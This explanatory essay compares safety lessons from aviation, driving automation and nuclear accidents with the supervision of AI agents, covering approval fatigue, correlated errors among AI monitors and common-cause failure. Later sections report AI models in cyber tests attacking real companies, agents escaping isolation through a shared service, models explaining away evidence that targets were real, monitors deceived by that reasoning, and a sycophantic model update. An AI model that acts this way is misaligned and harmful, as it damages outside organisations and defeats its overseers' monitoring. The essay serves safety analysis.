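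The BEA concluded that both the safety model and the crew had failed. Airlines, regulators and the manufacturer had assumed that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then identify the right procedure, an assumption similar to one Boeing later made about 737 MAX pilots. Crews in earlier incidents had often failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, or had doubted the stall warning. Nobody had treated this as a sign that the procedure was inadequate, because those flights had stayed close to their intended paths.

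In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum, €225,000 (Dawn, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026). According to Airways, the court held that the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The decision reversed a 2023 acquittal. Airbus (2026) is appealing to France's highest court and points out that the public prosecutor had argued against a conviction.

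### The test driver in Tempe

An Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Unlike the automation in the Air France cockpit, which handed over control abruptly, the car's system never handed over control. The operator's job was to watch the road and intervene.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. The operator was looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on it.

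The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* says the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, while its competitor Cruise kept two. The Uber unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

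The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, close to when the volunteers in the 1993 experiment began to miss failures. The similarity may be a coincidence, and watching a video is worse than a lapse of attention. But a car that drives itself well for most of a shift makes a phone more tempting, and a second person could have watched both the road and the operator. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have protected her even if no one was watching.

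### What aviation changed

Crew resource management is training in how pilots divide tasks, share information and challenge one another. American airlines began to adopt it around 1980, after crashes in which crews had the information they needed but failed to use it together. The training is now standard for airline pilots.

The co-pilots of Flight 447 first divided the work sensibly, with one flying and the other dealing with the fault, but their cooperation broke down within about a minute. One co-pilot took the controls without a proper handover, and the other took them back without a word. The BEA judged that crew resource management was fragile in an unexpected situation. It also found that instructors had no common standard for assessing these skills, so nobody could compare crews objectively.

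When a crew copes well, there is no accident to investigate, so one crash does not show that the training is useless. But it is also hard to show that the training prevents crashes, because fatal accidents are rare and aircraft and instruments improved over the same decades. The case for it rests largely on the plausible idea that two pilots who talk to each other will catch more mistakes.

The BEA also recommended that pilots regularly practise flying by hand near a stall, including at high altitude, and that simulator exercises include surprises. By 2019 American and European regulators required airline pilots to train for stalls and loss of control. These requirements directly address the gap in the co-pilots' training, but pilots who come to a simulator for stall training expect a stall, so they learn the manoeuvre more easily than they learn to cope with the shock.

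Improving displays relies less on pilots having practised recently. The BEA asked regulators to consider showing pilots the wing's angle to the air, which they could not read directly on the A330. It also questioned whether the guidance bars should reappear automatically after disappearing. Fitts and Jones found in 1947 that pilots of all levels of experience misread badly designed instruments. This supports improving displays in general, but doesn't show that these particular changes would help.

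With a more reliable sensor, the pilots would not have had to take over. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the probes with a different model. Air France made the change on its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

### Approving an agent's commands

Many AI coding agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of its agent, Claude Code, develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

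Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. But 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off the requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Users are more critical of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, and reject 39 per cent of them. They can judge a plan as a whole, although they may reject many for reasons other than safety.

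Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice danger. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6 per cent of testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

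This resembles the decline in the complacency experiments, but the testers had less reason to care than a programmer would, because they were working in an artificial environment on projects that were not their own. Their results are therefore a weak guide to how often an engineer would approve the deletion of her own company's database. They still suggest that asking people more often makes them answer less carefully each time.

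### An AI model as supervisor

Bainbridge also had doubts about using a computer to help the supervisor. In one study she cited, computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an AI check the default for most individual users and small teams. A classifier, a model trained to sort commands into safe and dangerous, now reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 89 per cent of the same 1,053 dangerous commands given to the testers, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. The following breakdown is inferred from the published totals.

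| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the two safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The testers added almost nothing to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. They probably caught fewer because some commands are hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

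The comparison favours AI so strongly that the artificial setting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, Anthropic was judging its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

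Deliberate attacks are a harder test of the classifier. The safety company Apollo Research inserted harmful actions into records of real programming sessions, and the classifier initially missed 12 per cent of them. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve it, the miss rate fell to 7 per cent on a set that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. In another evaluation, 720 attempts to hijack Claude through malicious instructions in web pages or other material all failed with the classifier on. The classifier explains little of this result, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded without it.

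The arrangement still leaves people with the hard cases. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may not have followed the work for hours, like a plant operator who arrives in the middle of an emergency. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, people supervising an agent can usually have it wait while they read what it has done.

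Both the AI check and the person need evidence of what the agent is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before their release, defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is now commonly another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in frontier models, some faster than the institute had expected. Better training for human reviewers would not solve this problem, because they rely on much of the same evidence as the AI monitor.

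## Safeguards that fail together

Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth. In a typical water-cooled reactor, radioactive material reaches the public only if it escapes the metal tubes that hold the fuel, then the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and then the containment building. If the normal pumps stop, emergency pumps keep the fuel cool, and diesel generators can power them. These safeguards work as long as whatever disables one doesn't also disable the next.

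In the 1990s, the psychologist James Reason popularised a picture of how safeguards fail together, in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. Some holes come from people's actions at the time, such as an operator skipping a step. Others come from conditions that may have existed for years, such as a poor design or a small maintenance budget. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they line up through every slice.

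The Swiss cheese model explains why serious accidents are rare and why investigators usually find several causes, but it can't be used to calculate how often the holes will line up. One cut to a maintenance budget may open a hole in every slice at once, yet drawing the slices separately can suggest that their holes are unrelated.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two monitors watch an AI agent, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions will get past both. The same calculation applies to any duplicated parts that fail independently.

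If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects both, the two monitors miss 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 action in 1,000, for that shared reason. Each also misses 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, of actions for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide with probability 0.009², or 0.000081. The pair therefore misses 0.001081 of actions, about 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times the 1 in 10,000 expected if all their misses were independent.

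A failure of several safeguards for one shared reason is a common-cause failure. The calculation is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed for reactor safety systems in the mid-1970s. If each of two safeguards fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of those failures has a shared cause, then

P(both fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

A third monitor of the same kind would barely help. In the model, the shared cause disables every safeguard, so all three would miss about 1 action in 999, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. Two monitors would miss about 1 in 1,700 if the shared fraction were halved to a twentieth. *β* is hard to estimate because engineers rely on records of past failures, which are scarce for reliable equipment and don't exist for a new kind of machine.

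### Fire, flood and a copied program

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame lit the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including cables for systems meant to back each other up. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Its operators used pumps intended for other jobs to keep the fuel covered with water.

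American regulators later required plants to separate the cables of duplicate safety systems by distance or by fire-resistant barriers. These rules help keep a single fire from disabling both systems, but they do little to protect against a flood that reaches both.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the power grid, and its diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which the owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Most of the generators and much of the switchgear were in basements. Two generators in a separate building survived, but the water had reached the switchgear that connected them to the reactors, and three reactor cores melted.

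One of the plant's 13 generators kept working. It was cooled by air instead of seawater, and its switchgear stayed dry. It powered Unit 6, and workers ran a cable from there to Unit 5. Both reactors were already shut down for inspection and so needed less cooling, but without that generator they too would have been in danger.

Safeguards that run the same software are the extreme case of failing together. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, tracked its motion with two identical computers running the same program. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the space programmers had given it, and the active computer shut down. The backup had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The rocket then swerved and broke up.

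The calculation came from the slower-moving Ariane 4 and had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The inquiry board found that the programme's engineers had planned only for random hardware faults. Shutting down one computer and switching to an identical one makes sense for faults of that kind.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the backup. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether programs written by different people fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the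 answers with those of a reference program.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The students had worked separately, but parts of the problem were hard for all of them. Some made the same mistake, and others made different mistakes in handling the same difficult cases, so their programs still failed on the same inputs.

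Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of using multiple program versions, and some of his colleagues objected that students working under loose rules were a poor model of professional software development. They argued that a stricter process would have removed many of the shared errors. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently and had never called the method useless.

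Their data support that reply. By the published counts, three randomly chosen versions that vote on the answer would fail about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have made failures several hundred times less frequent. The critics may well have been right that professionals would share fewer errors, so the factor of 19 is specific to this experiment. But anyone who multiplies two programs' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together needs more evidence of independence than the fact that different people wrote them.

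### AI models that make the same mistakes

Companies often use one language model to check another, and hope that a model from a different developer will have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make different mistakes, using existing records of exam answers. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choice. In another set, of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice.

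Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of this agreement may be an artefact, because if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not measure how often that happens, so it is not *β*.

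Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for agreement by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so raw agreement is a poor guide. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is zero for independent models and one for models that always agree with full confidence. They too found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

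They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

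Adding judges soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models supplies about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In the standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. A value of 2.2 for nine judges implies a correlation of about 0.39, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The study found almost no gain beyond five judges, and no way of weighting their votes made up for the overlap.

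The correlation is even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The study compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. Some of the gap may reflect the choice of questions, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

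Using a different type of model may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and models built specifically to make decisions applied written marking criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. The cause is unclear, but the criteria may have left out conventions that the human markers took for granted. If so, the shared errors came from the markers and their instructions, just as those of Knight and Leveson's students came from the difficult cases.

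*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a factual claim against evidence when a panel's approval of it looks risky. Documents contain errors too, but mostly for different reasons than a language model's output does. An agent's actions can similarly be checked against a log of the computer's activity, provided the agent cannot edit the log. None of these studies measured how often two monitors miss the same dangerous action, so there is not yet a reliable value of *β* to use in the formula for AI monitors.

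### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 several AI developers found that models taking cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. In these tests, a model must break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers run them before release to learn how dangerous a model could be.

Anthropic described four such incidents in September. An outside partner had built all four tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented company in its test. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

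The partner was a testing company called Irregular, which also worked for Anthropic's competitors. When one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems, Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Irregular called this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported (CNN, published by ABC7 San Francisco as *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular confirmed that the same problems caused that incident (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). These competing developers had separate models and safety teams but shared a single point of failure.

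In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's agents got past barriers that were in place. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran during internal tests on isolated computers that shared a service for installing software. Agents used this service first to leave each other messages and then, by exploiting previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. Once one agent had found a way out, others could follow. The agents' isolation from each other and from the internet depended on the same service, so the two safeguards were not independent.

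The UK AI Security Institute also reported harmful actions against real people and organisations during its tests, in which internet access was intentional. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, quotes the institute's explanation that it had also turned off misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

### Which safeguards were independent

On paper, Anthropic and OpenAI each had several safeguards between a model and the outside world. Few were working during the tests.

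| Safeguard | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | OpenAI's internal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Open by mistake | In place, but agents got round it |
| Protections used on released models | Cyber safeguards off | Not applied |
| Live monitoring | Not in place | Existed, but did not cover these tests |
| The model's own training | One model stopped on recognising a real target, others continued | Some agents refused to take part, others continued |

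The protections were off because developers wanted to measure the models' full ability. This is reasonable, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that it is safe when the models are properly contained. So the protections were absent because everyone trusted the containment. The models were also told there was no internet, based on the same false belief, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

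That left the model's training, a separate but weak safeguard. In July Anthropic thought its models had attacked real systems mostly because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers changed the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most reruns.

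Monitors can repeat this error. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

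The clearest examples of independent safeguards came from outside the companies. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI security alert led to the agents. The public software library that received Mythos 5's package removed it automatically after about an hour. Both safeguards belonged to organisations that did not share the developers' assumptions, but both acted only after some harm had occurred. Outside detection was also unreliable, as neither of the two victims Anthropic first reached had noticed anything.

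Anthropic's search for further incidents has a similar weakness. Its first search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of records that contained the fourth case. A wider search scanned about 481 million records, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents and nothing else as severe. But a Claude model may overlook what another Claude model wrongly considered harmless, so Anthropic had good reason to also give METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records.

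The incidents led two American senators to demand information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). They also prompted David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI product launches and had just left the company, to write an essay in *The Atlantic* in October. He said the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wants AI developers to work like the aviation and nuclear industries, with redundant safety layers and slow, careful planning, so that "occasional and inevitable human error does not open a door to disaster" (Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*).

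The incidents support him on human error, since one wrong setting at one contractor exposed three developers. They give less support to the value of layers in themselves, because OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught its agents but had not applied them to these tests. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. It is also rebuilding its networks so that one compromised service does not give access to the internet. The network change is the same kind of repair as separating the cables after Browns Ferry.

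Robinson also warns about models that can detect when they are being tested. This ability would be a common cause of failure for safeguards that rely on testing. An unsafe model that had it might pass a hundred separate safety tests before release.

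## Accidents that arise from complexity

Safeguards can also fail for unrelated and fairly minor reasons and together cause an accident that nobody foresaw. Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He concluded that some technologies will always have them, however hard people try to prevent them.

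### A valve that stuck open

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water heated a second loop of water, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank of water and steam, called the pressuriser, kept the reactor's pressure steady. No instrument measured how much water covered the fuel, so operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser.

At four in the morning, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. Backup pumps started, but two valves that someone had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked their water. A maintenance tag on the control panel covered one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. Heat built up in the reactor, the pressure rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down. The fuel still needed water, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown.

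After about 13 seconds the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. Its light on the panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light was actually wired to the power supply of the device that opened the valve, so it went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, whether or not it closed.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. The water level in the pressuriser rose, partly because water elsewhere was turning to steam and pushing the rest towards the open valve. Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill, because without its cushion of steam a surge in pressure could break a pipe. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so at about four and a half minutes they stopped one emergency pump and reduced the flow from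 the other. The reactor was still losing water through the open valve.

Some of the evidence pointed the other way. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had leaked for weeks, so the operators were used to a high reading there. The gauge for the tank that collected the escaping water was behind the main panel. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. Eight minutes in, an operator found the two closed valves and opened them, but the more serious problem, the open relief valve, remained.

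After more than an hour, the main cooling pumps were shaking because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators switched them off to protect them, and the water around the top of the fuel soon boiled away. Two hours and 22 minutes into the accident, they closed a second valve behind the stuck one, at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived. Steady cooling did not return until the evening. Over half the core had melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

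### The warning from Davis-Besse

The first part of this accident had already happened in Ohio on 24 September 1977, when the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, lost the water supply to one of its steam generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, records that the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. The pressuriser filled, and the operators cut the emergency water. After roughly 20 to 25 minutes they realised what had happened and closed the second valve. The reactor had been running at about 9 per cent of full power, so the fuel was producing little heat and was not damaged.

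In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same operator actions at high power could leave the fuel uncovered by cooling water, and he proposed new instructions for operators. Another department had questions about the proposal that nobody settled, and the instructions did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident there 13 months later. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to share such lessons.

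Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His own crew had made the same mistake with the same training, which is good evidence that the fault didn't lie with the particular people on shift.

### Perrow's two dimensions

In the 2001 encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, any one of which the operators could easily have handled by itself. Three had happened before. The fourth was the failure of a safety device, a misleading light that engineers had added the year before, after an earlier incident with the relief valve.

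He attributes such accidents to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. A chemical plant has it if waste heat from one stage warms another. An assembly line is "linear", because a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The second is tight coupling, which means the links between parts are so direct or fast that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision before it does much damage.

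| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Systems in the top right-hand corner of Perrow's chart are complex and tightly coupled. Small failures in them combine in ways that baffle the operators, and the effects spread before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow calls an accident "normal" if complexity and tight coupling make it unavoidable in the long run, even if it is very rare. He placed systems on the chart by his own judgement, and not always consistently. The chart puts mining on the complex side, but the text of the same entry describes it as linear.

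Perrow also doubts that an organisation can combine the central control that tight coupling requires with the local control that complexity requires. He argues that tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top see the whole system. But when small faults combine in an odd way, only people close to the equipment can make sense of them.

Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes one of Charles Perrow's examples, the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* also cites Chernobyl,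 where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow doesn't count Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Challenger shuttle or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as normal accidents, because he says people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. So his theory covers only a minority of well-known disasters, and Davis-Besse makes it doubtful whether Three Mile Island is one of that minority. Dunn had described the dangerous sequence in writing a year before it happened at Three Mile Island. Complexity still explains why the operators there were confused for two hours, but not why nobody had told them what to look for. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that ordinary management failures, such as ignoring warnings, explain the accident better than complexity does.

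### Organisations that rarely fail

In 1984 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work but had few accidents, which the group called high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine pilot, arranged for the group to spend time on two US Navy aircraft carriers, as Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts. The group also studied air traffic control and an electricity grid.

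Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe aircraft carriers that operated reliably even though almost the whole crew changed every 40 months or so and half the officers left each year. Nobody on board knew every task involved in launching and landing aircraft, and much of the knowledge was unwritten. Crews coped by training constantly, and nearly everyone was teaching someone else while learning a job. The researchers came to think that the turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning routines that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. When the Navy cut one ship's pre-deployment training by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly increased.

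The most striking finding is that, despite a carrier's steep formal hierarchy, the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may immediately halt all flight operations, and has a duty to do so on seeing a danger. Nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong. The crew resolves Perrow's dilemma by switching between central and local control as the situation requires. Karl Weick, a psychologist who worked with the group, explained that this can work because people who share a strong culture will make similar decisions without waiting for orders.

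Dulac and colleagues doubt that the examples test Perrow's theory. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, carefully limit the handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay its aircraft or divert them. Both systems therefore have slack, and their safety is what Perrow would expect of loosely coupled systems. The critics also point out that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

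The safety record improved greatly over the long term. According to Flight Safety Australia, the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the fleet had also shrunk a great deal, and in the years after 1946 carriers gained angled decks, better landing lights and approach radar. The figures can't separate the effect of training and culture from that of better equipment. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same school of research, acknowledges that the original studies looked at units that may not have been typical of the larger organisations they belonged to.

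### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American military's records of accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, so the case seemed likely to favour the high-reliability school.

He found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

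Another case involved a bomber that the Air Force kept circling near its base at Thule, Greenland, as a safeguard. If the early-warning radar there went silent, the crew could see whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968, the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had the bomber hit the radar station, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, just as they would in an attack.

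Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. According to Perrow, he also added to it by arguing that military units often failed to learn from accidents, or drew the wrong lesson, because they had their own interests to protect. That is a serious problem for the high-reliability account, which relies on learning. The near misses are more ambiguous evidence. They all ended safely, sometimes because an alert person did the right thing, and La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed organisations could prevent all accidents.

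### What engineers can change, and what they can't know

Leveson, who co-wrote the 2011 critique, accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis but not his pessimism. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow's argument counts against redundancy, which adds parts, but that redundancy is among the least effective ways of making a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling, or shape two connectors so that nobody can plug them in the wrong way round. They also don't have to foresee every accident, since a lifeboat is useful whatever sinks the ship.

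The critique is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommends making some risky systems simpler and more loosely coupled, and shrinking or abandoning others. He doubts that companies will sacrifice efficiency to do so. But Three Mile Island supports Leveson on the engineering. After the accident, regulators required a direct indication of the relief valve's position, which would have removed the operators' main reason for thinking the valve was shut.

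The sociologist John Downer thinks some accidents are unavoidable for a different reason. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Boeing's engineers had expected any crack in the skin to stop at reinforcing strips and open a small flap, which would let the air out gradually. Instead, glue had failed along a joint, and many tiny cracks at neighbouring rivets merged into one long tear.

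Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a false assumption that engineers had good reasons to hold. It can happen in a single piece of metal, without complexity or tight coupling. Every test depends on a theory about which conditions matter, and engineers can't test all their theories. Unlike with Perrow's accidents, engineers learn something new from these, so the same one is unlikely to happen again. Epistemic accidents should be most common in new kinds of technology.

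Aloha 243 is an imperfect example because investigators blamed the airline's maintenance for missing the damage, and regulators had ordered inspections of some of these joints the previous year. But the general argument applies strongly to AI, where developers rely on tests and have only a partial theory of what they are testing.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators traced the start to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

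The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That afternoon it was a poor sign, because fast trading programs were buying the contracts and quickly selling them to each other. Suppose the fund's program sells 100 contracts in a minute and each changes hands *m* times. These trades add 100*m* to the volume, so the program sells another 9*m* contracts in the next minute. If *m* is above about 11, 9*m* is more than 100, so the program's own sales are enough to make it sell faster. At the worst point, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

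The price of the futures contracts fell by about 5 per cent in under five minutes. Traders who link the futures and share markets passed the fall on to shares, and many automated systems stopped trading when they detected unusual prices. Few real offers to buy or sell remained, so some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Economists still disagree about how much the large order contributed to the fall, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that day.

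The crash fits Perrow's account well, because most of the programs did roughly what their owners intended and the harm came from their combination. The way it ended supports Leveson's view. The futures exchange had an automatic rule that paused trading for five seconds when further orders could push prices down sharply. After the pause, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause loosened the coupling, and nobody had to understand the cause of the crash for it to work.

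### Teams of AI agents

Separate changes can combine badly even within one AI model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that several changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem together.

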